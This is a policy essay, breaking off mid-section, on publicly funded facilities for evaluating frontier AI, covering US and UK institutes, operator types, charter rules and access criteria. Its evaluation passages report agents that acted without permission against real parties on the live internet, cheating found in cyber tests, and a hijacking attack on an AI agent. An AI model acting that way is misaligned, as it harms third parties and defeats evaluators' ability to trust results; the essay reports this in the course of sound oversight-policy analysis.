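# Shared public facilities for evaluating frontier AI systems: access, funding and allocation rules

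## What a shared AI evaluation facility is and what exists now

A shared evaluation facility is publicly funded infrastructure for testing AI systems, open to users outside the organization that runs it. Those users might be government agencies, university groups, nonprofits or companies. Science has long used this arrangement. For example, the US Department of Energy runs research installations called user facilities, where outside scientists work under standard agreements.

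Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, together with the software through which they act. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the trained refusals and filters that keep a released model from, for example, helping someone break into a network. A pre-release evaluation takes place before the developer offers the model to customers.

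Governments have been evaluating frontier AI systems for about three years. The UK founded its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both bodies test models themselves. People have only more recently begun to ask whether outsiders should be able to use similar facilities, and on what terms.

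### What an evaluation requires

An evaluator first needs access to the model, often in a different version from the one customers get. Developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the center. If a model refuses every question about a pathogen, the evaluator can't tell what the model knows about it. Open-weight models are easier to get because their developers publish the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), so anyone can download and test them. CAISI did this in April 2026 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, NIST reports. The evaluator then needs chips to run these models on.

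Closed models mostly run on the developer's machines, and evaluators pay by the token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes. The size of the token budget affects the result. When UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks in 2026, it set a budget of 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. An evaluator with a tenth of the money would probably have reported weaker performance.

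Tests of dangerous skills also need a secure environment, because a leak could endanger third parties. For hacking, evaluators use a cyber range, a controlled simulation of a real computer network in which an AI agent works through a task over many steps. UK AISI compared two such ranges in an exercise with seven models and 122 runs. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reported that in 10 of those runs an agent acted without permission on the live internet, against real people and organisations.

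A facility also needs specialist staff. Experts in biology or network security write the questions and marking schemes, and their own scores are used to calibrate the automatic graders. They also do red teaming, spending days trying to get a model to give harmful help. Some studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with an ordinary internet search. Some staff may need security clearance, because a detailed account of how an attack would unfold draws on sensitive information about methods and likely attackers. In the US, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of frontier models (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

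### One evaluation from request to report

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published a test of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The test is a good example because the institute disclosed a lot about how it went.

An evaluator starts by requesting a model and choosing a risk to test. UK AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that it gives priority to systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and that it tries to map a specific pathway to harm before designing a test. For Zero Energy, the pathway was an AI agent breaking into a well-defended company without human help.

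UK AISI built its simulated company network with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the architecture, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had three separate Windows environments (corporate, management and research), signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. The builders did not plant a route through it for the agent to find. UK AISI said in a blog quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) that designing, building and securing the network took five months.

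The models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off. Each began on an attacker's machine connected to the network, with no login credentials or internet access. Its only instruction was to take administrative control of the research environment by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. This goal is simple to score because the agent either produces the hash or doesn't. Evaluators also need to compare results with human performance or with other models, and here the comparison was with the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

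Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra breached a simulated network in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12, and an infrastructure fault stopped the other attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429 per solution.

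After the runs, someone has to read what the agents did, because a pass may mean that the agent found a shortcut. UK AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In Zero Energy, the evaluators saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments and repair their own tools, behaviour they had not seen on earlier ranges. They also found that they had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

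The technical report gives the result and notes that the test had no human defenders, one Windows protection turned off, and a small network with no cloud services. UK AISI called its findings a lower bound on what the models can do, since bigger budgets or human steering could raise the scores. That reasoning is fair, but correcting the router fault would lower the scores, and only a rerun on the corrected network can show by how much. NCSC published a companion post advising British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

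Developers are also an audience for these evaluations. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American center found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, having had early access to the product and later access to the released version. The center combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI presents the exercise as a way to find and fix such flaws with outside help.

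Deeper evaluations take longer. Under AISI's 2024 scheme, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests that add manual work take one to two weeks, and full red teaming or studies with human subjects take several weeks. Under EO 14409, the US government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of early access, which is barely enough for the deepest tests. Building another environment like Zero Energy would take longer than that, so the environment has to be ready before access begins.

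### The case for sharing, and the case against it

Zero Energy also shows why people propose sharing. At the median price, a dozen GPT-6.2 Astra runs cost about $2,000, which is very little compared with the cost of five months of specialist labour. Nearly all the expense comes before the first run, so each additional evaluator who uses the range adds little to the total.

UK AISI had meant the range to stay hard for some time, but two models solved it on first use. The institute now warns that new ranges may be out of date before it finishes them. A test that goes out of date this quickly is worth its cost only if many evaluators use it soon. UK AISI does plan to run other companies' models on Zero Energy, but each additional user is another way for the design to leak into the data developers use to train their next model.

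Evaluators also duplicate each other's work. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra too, on three test suites of its own, and some of that work surely overlapped with the government's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 small challenges at least once, completed 39% of the "Hard" tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real systems, and solved none of the "Elite" ones. Sharing that removed this kind of duplication would lose information, because the two evaluations together show that a model that beat a hardened simulated network on every completed run still failed the hardest tasks on real software and hardware.

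The stronger argument seems to be that many people who could design a good test have no machines to run it on and no way to obtain the model. NIST acknowledges in the *FAQs* on its own testing program that precise evaluation needs "a substantial amount of infrastructure". Michael Papka, who directs the computing facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, made a similar case in Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service*. He said a shared service that runs AI models for scientists lets them work without building and maintaining their own equipment. The idea of a shared facility predates today's frontier systems. In *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, Huang (2022) proposed a NIST facility where agencies would submit the AI models they buy, with information on each model's purpose and training data, and get back a report card.

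However, depending on one institution is risky. CAISSI has no permanent leader, it has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. If every American evaluator had depended on the center's machines, these problems would have affected them all. Technical faults can spread in the same way. The misconfigured router affected one institute's results, but in a range used by twenty groups it would affect all twenty sets of results, and comparing them would not reveal the fault because they would agree.

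Huang argued that models differ too much in their uses for any uniform testing scheme, and wanted researchers to choose the tests case by case. A dominant facility could unintentionally impose uniformity through its default token budget or ready-made tests. The Federation of American Scientists sees a similar problem in EO 14409, under which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a "covered" frontier model and decides which models meet it. It proposes bringing in outside assessors from federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which contractors run to do long-term research for US agencies.

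The third objection is the risk of theft. Anthropic says Chinese competitors have already tried to extract information about how its models work, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. A facility that held several developers' unreleased models and the tests that reveal their most dangerous abilities would attract more attempts.

The first two objections apply more to having a single facility than to sharing itself, and a second facility with its own methods would answer much of both. Theft is different, because every new site that holds model weights has to be defended. Evaluators can share software without that risk, since no model has to be moved. UK AISI already gives away much of its software, including its testing framework Inspect and a tool for reading agents' logs. However, free software doesn't help a university group that can't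 get access to the model.

### What exists in late 2026

Of the existing facilities, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) comes closest to being open to all applicants. It was launched in July 2026 by a part of NIST separate from CAISI. There are two ways to take part (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit an unpublished dataset with a task and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on data that none of the models can have seen in training. Anyone who accepts the participation agreement may apply. NIST tests models in order of arrival, as capacity allows, but in the early phases it selects datasets by how easy they would be to add and how useful they would be.

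The program is small so far. It opened with three tests, all of which involve interpreting images, and none of which concerns weapons, hacking or loss of control. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons), 10,000 on variants in the human genome and 3,000 on spotting public safety events. The list of models had one entry, an unnamed open-source example from autumn 2025. NIST plans to expand the program to hundreds of tests over four phases.

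AITE's disclosure rules would also deter some frontier developers, such as companies with unannounced models. NIST protects submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for material that is sensitive but not secret. But it posts the results for every submitted system, along with the name of the organisation that submitted it. User facilities call this non-proprietary use, in which the user accepts publication and normally pays nothing.

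The Department of Energy has older and larger resources. Its *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* lists dedicated AI testbeds at seven national laboratories, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes. Most of the work concerns new kinds of chips, but the department also lends machines to several other agencies and joins them in red teaming for risks including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

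Two newer platforms come from the Department of Energy's cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Mjölnir, which opened in April 2026, lets utilities, vendors and research institutions upload a model and attack it to see whether it misbehaves or leaks data (Department of Energy, *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed*, 2026). Stormbreaker followed in July and extends Mjölnir to large language models and agents. Users can change one component at a time, such as the prompt or the tools, or make a scenario harder until the model fails (Department of Energy, *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026).

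MITRE, a contractor that runs several federally funded research and development centers, has a Federal AI Sandbox in Virginia with 248 Nvidia H100 chips (MITRE, 2026). Running continuously, the chips would supply about 2.2 million accelerator-hours a year (an accelerator-hour is one AI chip used for one hour). The agencies that sponsor MITRE's work use the chips to build and test systems for purposes such as weather modelling and benefits administration.

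| Facility | Operator | Permitted users | Purpose | Charge | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | NIST, US Commerce Department | Own staff; evaluators from other agencies; selected partners | National-security tests of frontier and foreign models | Not stated | Leads unclassified evaluations; agreements with developers also allow classified testing |
| UK AISI | AISI, UK government | Own staff and invited partners; software open to all | Tests of frontier capabilities and safeguards | Not stated; much software free | Not stated |
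| AI Technology Evaluation | NIST, US Commerce Department | Anyone who accepts the participation agreement | Comparison of models on unpublished data | Not stated | Controlled unclassified information |
| Energy Department AI testbeds | Department of Energy, seven national laboratories | Researchers through the host laboratory; agencies, universities and industry through joint projects | Mainly chip and software research; some red teaming | Not stated | Varies from open to classified |
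| Argonne inference service | Argonne National Laboratory, as Nextgov/FCW describes it | Energy Department researchers, including eight other laboratories | Running open-weight and scientific models for research | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mjölnir, with Stormbreaker | Lawrence Livermore and the Department of Energy | Utilities, vendors, laboratories, research institutions and other qualified organisations | Security and reliability of AI in energy systems | Not stated | Not stated |
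| Federal AI Sandbox | MITRE | Federal agencies that sponsor MITRE | Building and testing AI for government tasks | Not stated | Controlled unclassified information |

CAISSI and UK AISI are the two bodies that clearly test frontier systems before release. CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Neither body advertises a way for outsiders to apply for time. CAISSI does work with some outside partners by agreement, though this is not the same as having a published rule on who may have access. More than 10 agencies take part in its national-security testing group, according to NIST, and it has a cooperative research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. The company Scale has also published a chemistry test through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

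The other five take users from outside the operating body, though Argonne's service is limited to the Energy Department's laboratories and MITRE's to its federal sponsors. No operator in the table publicly claims to offer outside users an unreleased frontier model. The Energy Department's testbeds come close for government agencies, which can use them to red-team AI systems for the gravest risks, but the department does not name the models. Stormbreaker comes close for everyone else. It handles language models and agents, and can measure how useful they would be to someone attacking a power system. Organisations that want to use it email the department, which has published neither a list of available models nor admission criteria.

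## Choosing who runs the facility and whom it answers to

A facility's operator hires the staff, looks after the models and decides what to publish. Whoever oversees the operator controls its budget and can usually replace its head, and the developers whose models it tests can often refuse to cooperate. The choice of operator affects how well the facility can recruit and resist pressure from its overseers and from developers.

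Four types of organisation could realistically run the facility. An agency office, such as CAISI or UK AISI, is part of a government department and employs civil servants. A contractor-run laboratory, such as Lawrence Livermore, belongs to the government, but an outside organisation employs the staff and manages the work. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) works under a long-term agreement with a sponsoring agency. An independent nonprofit has its own board and receives public money through grants or contracts.

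In US law the types overlap, since Energy Department laboratories such as Los Alamos are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). The practical difference is that an existing laboratory already has buildings, computers and guards, which a new FFRDC has to find.

| Operator | Hiring and pay | Outside money | Protection from ministers | Protection from developers | Set-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
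| Agency office | Civil service rules and pay caps, unless the law makes exceptions | Tightly limited | Weak, because ministers appoint and remove the head | Good on money, weak on access where developers volunteer their models | Months |
| Existing contractor-run laboratory | Contractor's own terms | Possible through contracts and fees | Moderate, because the department owns the site and supervises the work | Depends on how much work it does for industry | Months for a first service |
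| New FFRDC | Contractor's own terms | Restricted by the sponsoring agreement | Moderate, because the sponsor approves and funds the work | Good on money | 12 to 18 months from public notice |
| Independent nonprofit | Free to set its own | Free, unless the charter forbids it | Good on appointments, weak if one public grant pays for everything | Weak, unless the charter bars developers' money | Quick to found, slow to equip |

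### Staff, money and independence

The agency office's main disadvantage is pay. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for nearly all US government workers, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. Some also hold shares in AI companies, which makes it harder for a government to employ them.

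UK AISI pays lower salaries, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical people into government. It also has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, CAISI, which gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes keeping the agency form but making it much bigger, under the name "CAISI+". It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, and would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff under special hiring rules. For its first six months it would borrow classified computing from the Energy Department's laboratories. Reaching full capacity would take 18 months or more, largely because of the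 time needed to build a computing site secure against foreign governments. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a think tank's summary of the same plan, adds guaranteed minimum funding within existing appropriations and an exemption from freedom of information requests for sensitive commercial information.

More money would not give the office more power over developers. UK AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute lost access for 17 days, and no choice of operator would have prevented that.

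Contractor-run laboratories and FFRDCs can recruit from the same pool as industry, because the contractor employs the staff. They can also offer researchers the freedom to publish. The Federation of American Scientists says that many senior people in industry have been looking for university jobs at much lower salaries to get that freedom. If so, a facility that stops publishing also becomes a less attractive place to work.

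Using an existing national laboratory is the quickest way to get secure computing, but its department may supervise it closely. After concerns about how it managed its laboratories, the Energy Department increased its oversight, which led to complaints of micromanagement and lost flexibility. A panel convened by the Institute for Defense Analyses thought the best sponsors set research objectives and let the laboratory decide how to meet them. NASA has roughly this relationship with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages. NASA sets strategic goals, and the laboratory can propose its own missions. For an evaluation facility, the department would name the risks of concern and the laboratory would choose the tests. This division doesn't settle who decides whether to publish the results.

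The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new federally funded research and development center, the National AI Laboratory. A small version with a few dozen researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

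Creating an FFRDC is slow. Commerce would have to show that no existing body could meet the need, publish at least three notices over 90 days, and get its plan through a review by the White House budget office. It would then sign a renewable sponsoring agreement of at most five years. The department's National Cybersecurity FFRDC took 17 months from first notice to contract, and two models can be released and become obsolete in that time.

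Federal rules require an FFRDC to operate in the public interest, without organisational conflicts of interest, and to disclose its affairs to its sponsor, but they don't require public disclosure. Access would also be a problem for a shared facility, because FFRDCs start work at the request of federal bodies, and Commerce would approve each request. A university group with a good test would presumably need an agency to ask on its behalf, unless the sponsoring agreement set aside time for outsiders.

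Using existing federally funded research and development centers would be faster. The Federation of American Scientists wants outside assessors under Executive Order 14409 and named four centers that the Defense Department could designate, run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision.

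These centers would be well protected from developers but less so from the government, because they work under contract to the Defense Department. That department includes the National Security Agency, whose decisions the centers would be checking. Their expertise can also be limited. The Federation of American Scientists, in its case for a new laboratory, describes the AI work at Carnegie Mellon's center as focused on defence and not on comprehensive evaluation of frontier models. That center might judge a hacking test well but a biology test poorly.

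An independent nonprofit can set its own salaries, and ministers can't dismiss its director. It can also take money from anyone, so developers could become its main customers. The Associated Press notes that AI companies promoting independent evaluators can still limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. A House draft of June 2026 would partly address this. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would require large developers to hire a licensed auditor and give it enough access, and the auditor would report to the government center. But the developer would still be the auditor's client.

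A ban on developers' money would leave the nonprofit dependent on its public grant, which a minister could decline to renew even without the power to remove the director. Having several funders or a multi-year grant would reduce that risk. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, a nonprofit announced in October 2026, may eventually show how well the form works, but is too new to have a record. In the US, the Federation of American Scientists discusses a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that would collect private and philanthropic money for the agency, but doubts that it could supply enough technical capacity.

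The best compromise for a shared facility is probably to divide the work. An agency office would keep the classified tests and the official agreements with developers, and an FFRDC or nonprofit would run the machines that outsiders use. The Federation proposes a similar arrangement, with CAISI overseeing the new laboratory. However, a department may sponsor an FFRDC only if the government has enough expertise to judge its work. The Federation expects CAISI to provide that expertise, so a weak agency office would also weaken the laboratory.

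### CAISSI as a test case

CAISSI's history shows how exposed an agency office can be to political change. The Biden administration created it in 2023. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and criticised regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its main work of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks stayed largely the same. It took its present name after President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026.

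The changes of director did more damage than the changes of name. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to take the job in April 2026. The administration pushed him out after four days because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the government. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described his appointment as interim from the start. Arvind Raman has been acting head since then while remaining director of NIST.

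Burns's removal also makes it harder to recruit successors. Most of the people who know frontier models best have worked for a frontier developer. Requiring them to sell their shares protects the center from developers, but dismissing them over a past employer after they have sold gives other candidates reason to fear that they could do the same and still lose the job.

Another difficulty is that the center belongs to the Commerce Department, which can restrict the sale of the models developers volunteer for testing. In June 2026 the department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it lifted the controls at the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). *Who is Chris Fall?*, in Financial Express, reports that Fall took part in the talks with Anthropic about restoring access.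 A developer that volunteers a model therefore deals with the same official on both testing and restrictions.

By August 2026 Congress was asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports. The Associated Press account of the request to report informally to the White House followed in November, based on two former officials who spoke anonymously. It doesn't name the White House office involved, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the center. In October Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force that reports directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, but nothing published shows that this is the office involved.

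Critics of the arrangement fear that the administration will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, thinks that choosing security officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force treats model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

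For now the critics seem to have the better argument, though the hopeful reading has some merit. A warning about a dangerous model does little good unless it reaches someone who can act, and the CAISI+ plan would make the center's director the principal adviser on AI risks to the President and the National Security Council. But that plan would put the role in law and combine it with annual reports to Congress and an outside review. An informal request leaves no public record of what the White House asked for or whether anyone changed a finding. By November the center had a budget of $10 million and still no permanent director, so any new standing had brought it little.

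Congress was already asking about the missing reports in August, about three months before the Associated Press described the White House request as recent. The center therefore seems to have stopped publishing while it was still under the ordinary Commerce Department chain of command. Ending the White House arrangement might protect future findings, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to publish them.

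### Bills to put the center into law

No statute establishes CAISI, so a commerce secretary could close it as easily as Lutnick renamed it. In 2024, a Senate committee approved a version of the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would establish the center in law. Four senators from both parties reintroduced the bill in February 2026, with wider authority to hire technical experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

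Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has led the effort in the House, arguing mainly for continuity. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he told a hearing in January that it would be unhealthy for every new administration to create a new agency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, also supported putting the center into law but wanted it to concentrate on technical standards, so the two did not quite agree on the center's job. A center that mainly wrote standards would have much less need for secure machines or unreleased models.

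The bill that has advanced furthest in 2026 is H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced on 18 June. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. It would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the present level but less than a third of the lowest estimate for running CAISI+. Obernolte called the sum insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the figure in his earlier discussion draft, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit of 15 specially paid experts, who could earn no more than the Vice President.

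By mid-September, none of the AI bills the committee had approved had reached the House floor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped to combine them with others into a single bill for a vote in December. If that doesn't happen, H.R. 9363 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic partner on the earlier draft, is reworking their separate bill on frontier safety and may advance it without him. That could strain the partnership behind the House effort to put the center into law. But Senator Maria Cantwell, a sponsor of the Senate bill, is the senior Democrat on the committee that would handle it. A statute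 in 2027 looks plausible, but its terms are unsettled.

### What the charter should fix

H.R. 9363 is the closest thing to a charter that an American committee has approved, but most of what it leaves out would matter to a shared facility. Passing it as written would make the center harder to abolish but would do little to prevent a repeat of what happened in 2026.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the director, with no fixed term and no restriction on removal. A five- or six-year term would be better because it would run past the next presidential election. The charter should also require the minister to send the legislature written reasons before removing a director, and to name a permanent successor within a set time. American courts may not accept a strict limit on the executive's power to dismiss officials, but a duty to give reasons is a lighter restriction. If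 the facility is an FFRDC or nonprofit, the operator's board can appoint the director, and the charter can bar the sponsor from choosing or vetoing the person.

The bill's rule on reports is its weakest point. The director would have to publish standards and guidelines, but "may" publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". The halt in CAISSI's reports would have been lawful under that wording. A charter should instead require the facility to publish each of its own evaluations by a deadline, perhaps 60 days after the tests end or the day the developer releases the model, whichever is later. The duty would not cover users' evaluations, since their rights to publish depend on their agreements.

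Some material has to stay private, namely classified information, details that would help someone carry out an attack, security flaws that the developer hasn't had time to fix, and genuine trade secrets. These are reasons to remove particular passages, but rarely to withhold the whole report. For example, readers can learn how often a model broke into a simulated network without learning how. Embarrassment to the developer or the government should not count as a reason to withhold material.

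The confidentiality clause in H.R. 9363 would exempt information that developers supply from freedom of information requests, and forbid the center to make it public without the developer's consent. Developers need some such promise before they hand over an unreleased model. But a company could argue that test results reveal information about the model it supplied, and so claim a veto over the report. The charter should therefore say that findings belong to the facility. A developer could have two or three weeks to point out errors and trade secrets, and the facility could print the developer's response with the report. The clause would also stop governments from using what a developer shares to regulate that developer. That part is worth copying, because it seems to answer the worry about export controls.

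The facility should also publish a list of the reports it is withholding, with the date and reason for each. If even a model's name is secret, the facility can send the entry privately to a legislative committee. The reports stopped in 2026 without public explanation, and such a list would have revealed the gap within weeks. Someone other than the director should confirm each decision to withhold, so that a minister who wants a report suppressed has to persuade more than one person.

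The bill includes neither a users' committee nor an appeals process, understandably, since it describes a center that does its own testing. A shared facility needs both. The users should elect the committee, with seats reserved for universities and nonprofits so that large agencies don't fill it. The committee would comment on the choice of tests, the quality of service and the rules for dividing time, and the director would have to answer its recommendations in writing. It should have no power to approve or edit findings, because developers may well be users too and could use that power to influence reports on their own models.

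An appeals panel would hear complaints from applicants whom the facility has turned away, users who have lost access, and anyone who challenges a decision to withhold a report. Its members should come from outside both the facility and the sponsoring department, and some would need security clearance. Thirty days is a reasonable limit for deciding most cases, since a model may be out of date soon after that. Developers who dispute a finding could ask the panel to order a rerun, but the appeal should not delay publication, because a company could then appeal every unfavourable report to hide it until customers had bought the model.

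As a check on these rules, the CAISI+ plan would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, review the center after three years. The National Academies would separately study the quality of its science. H.R. 9363 has no outside review, but it requires an annual report to Congress on the center's budget, goals and performance measures. The bill would expire five years after becoming law, so an outside review in the third year would give Congress time to correct the charter before deciding whether to renew it.

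## Deciding who may use it and for what

A shared facility needs a published rule on who may use it, partly because an applicant can't sensibly appeal against criteria it has never seen. The operator has to decide which kinds of organisation may apply, how to choose among applicants, and what those admitted may do.

### Six classes of user

The host agency would mostly run national-security tests, often at short notice because a developer has offered a few weeks of early access. This work could crowd out everyone else's, since an agency that controls the facility can easily call its own tests urgent and offer outsiders whatever time remains.

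Other agencies would test models they plan to buy, or models that might cause harm in a field they oversee, such as banking. An agency that has already chosen a product may prefer an easy test to a hard one. A developer may also hold back a model if it thinks a regulator with powers over it will see the results.

Universities and nonprofits would invent new tests, repeat other people's, and study risks that no customer will pay to measure. Many of their staff are students or visitors who stay for a year or two, so the facility would have to keep training new people in safe handling. Their papers could also accidentally reveal an attack method.

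Commercial evaluators sell testing and would like to use an expensive cyber range for client work. If they are given access, public money could subsidise one firm against its competitors. The client may also be the model's developer, which gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient.

Developers would want to try their unreleased models on hard, unpublished tests. They might then train the next model on what they learned, or run a test many times and advertise the best result.

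Foreign government bodies would test models that their citizens already use, especially in their own languages, and might want to check the host country's findings. But they could take sensitive methods abroad, and their access could change with diplomatic relations, as UK AISI found in September 2026.

### Merit, payment, priority and open access

The European Commission's *European Charter for Access to Research Infrastructures* (2024), a non-binding guide for Europe's shared laboratories and computing centres, sets out four modes of access, which a facility may combine.

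In the excellence-driven mode, experts review each application for scientific quality, originality and feasibility. In the priority-driven mode, the facility favours proposals that address a need it has defined in advance, such as a crisis, a societal problem or training. In the market-driven mode, the user and the facility sign a fee-based agreement, which may stay confidential. Wide virtual access covers data and digital tools that many people can use at once, so the facility doesn't select users.

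Open access of the third kind suits test software, old test questions and published results, which every class can have on the same terms. It doesn't suit an unreleased model running on scarce chips, for which the other three modes apply to the classes roughly as follows.

| User class | Scientific merit | Payment | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host agency | Useful as a check on its methods | From its own budget | Main basis, for new models and emergencies |
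| Other agencies | For research projects | By transfer from their budgets | Main basis, for purchases and urgent risks |
| Universities and nonprofits | Main basis | Few could afford it | For risks the facility has named in advance |
| Commercial evaluators | For work they will publish | Main basis for client work | In an emergency |
| Developers | For research on methods that they will publish | Main basis | Before a release that worries the government |
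| Foreign government bodies | For joint research | Possible, but only after political approval | Main basis, under an agreement between governments |

Merit is the fairest basis for granting access to most outsiders, but reviewers need a definition of it. CERIC-ERIC's *Applicability and challenges related to the Charter for Open Access* (2021), a review by a European research consortium, criticized the Charter's earlier version for not defining scientific excellence, peer review or restricted access. The Charter's new version explains how peer review should work but still doesn't define excellence. If an evaluation facility's panel took excellence to mean originality, it would tend to reject someone who wants to repeat an existing test, even one with a known fault like Zero Energy's. The facility therefore should not adopt a research funder's criteria unchanged. Its reviewers should ask whether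 the result could change a decision, whether the test measures what the applicant claims, and whether the team can handle the material safely.

Users who pay for a facility can usually keep their data private. Under the Department of Energy's *Access to High Technology User Facilities at DOE National Laboratories*, commercial users can do so, with limited exceptions, by signing an agreement to pay the full cost. Facilities that test frontier models need an exception for grave dangers, because a developer could otherwise pay for a test, learn that its model helps people make weapons, and tell nobody. Paying users should have to accept that the facility will report such dangers to the responsible government office.

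European policy is moving towards easier access for companies. In July 2026 the Commission adopted a separate charter for industrial users, with six voluntary principles, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission adopts Charter of Access for Industrial Users to RTIs* (2026). The charter is meant to reduce paperwork and legal work for firms that test products before selling them, which would help a small evaluator more than a large developer with its own lawyers.

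Priority is the easiest basis to abuse, since a minister can declare almost anything urgent. The facility should publish its priorities each year and give reasons whenever it uses one to move a project forward. The Charter already calls for facilities to explain their decisions to applicants, and it permits quotas and restricted user groups only if facilities announce them clearly.

### Wind tunnels for industry's prototypes

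The best precedent for letting companies test prototypes at a public facility is the U.S. Congress' *Unitary Wind Tunnel Plan Act of 1949*. It authorised up to $136 million for supersonic wind tunnels at the laboratories of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, NASA's predecessor. Government staff would run the tunnels, but the tunnels would be "available primarily to industry" for testing experimental aircraft and missiles. The Committee had to allocate testing time in the public interest, considering both military and civilian needs.

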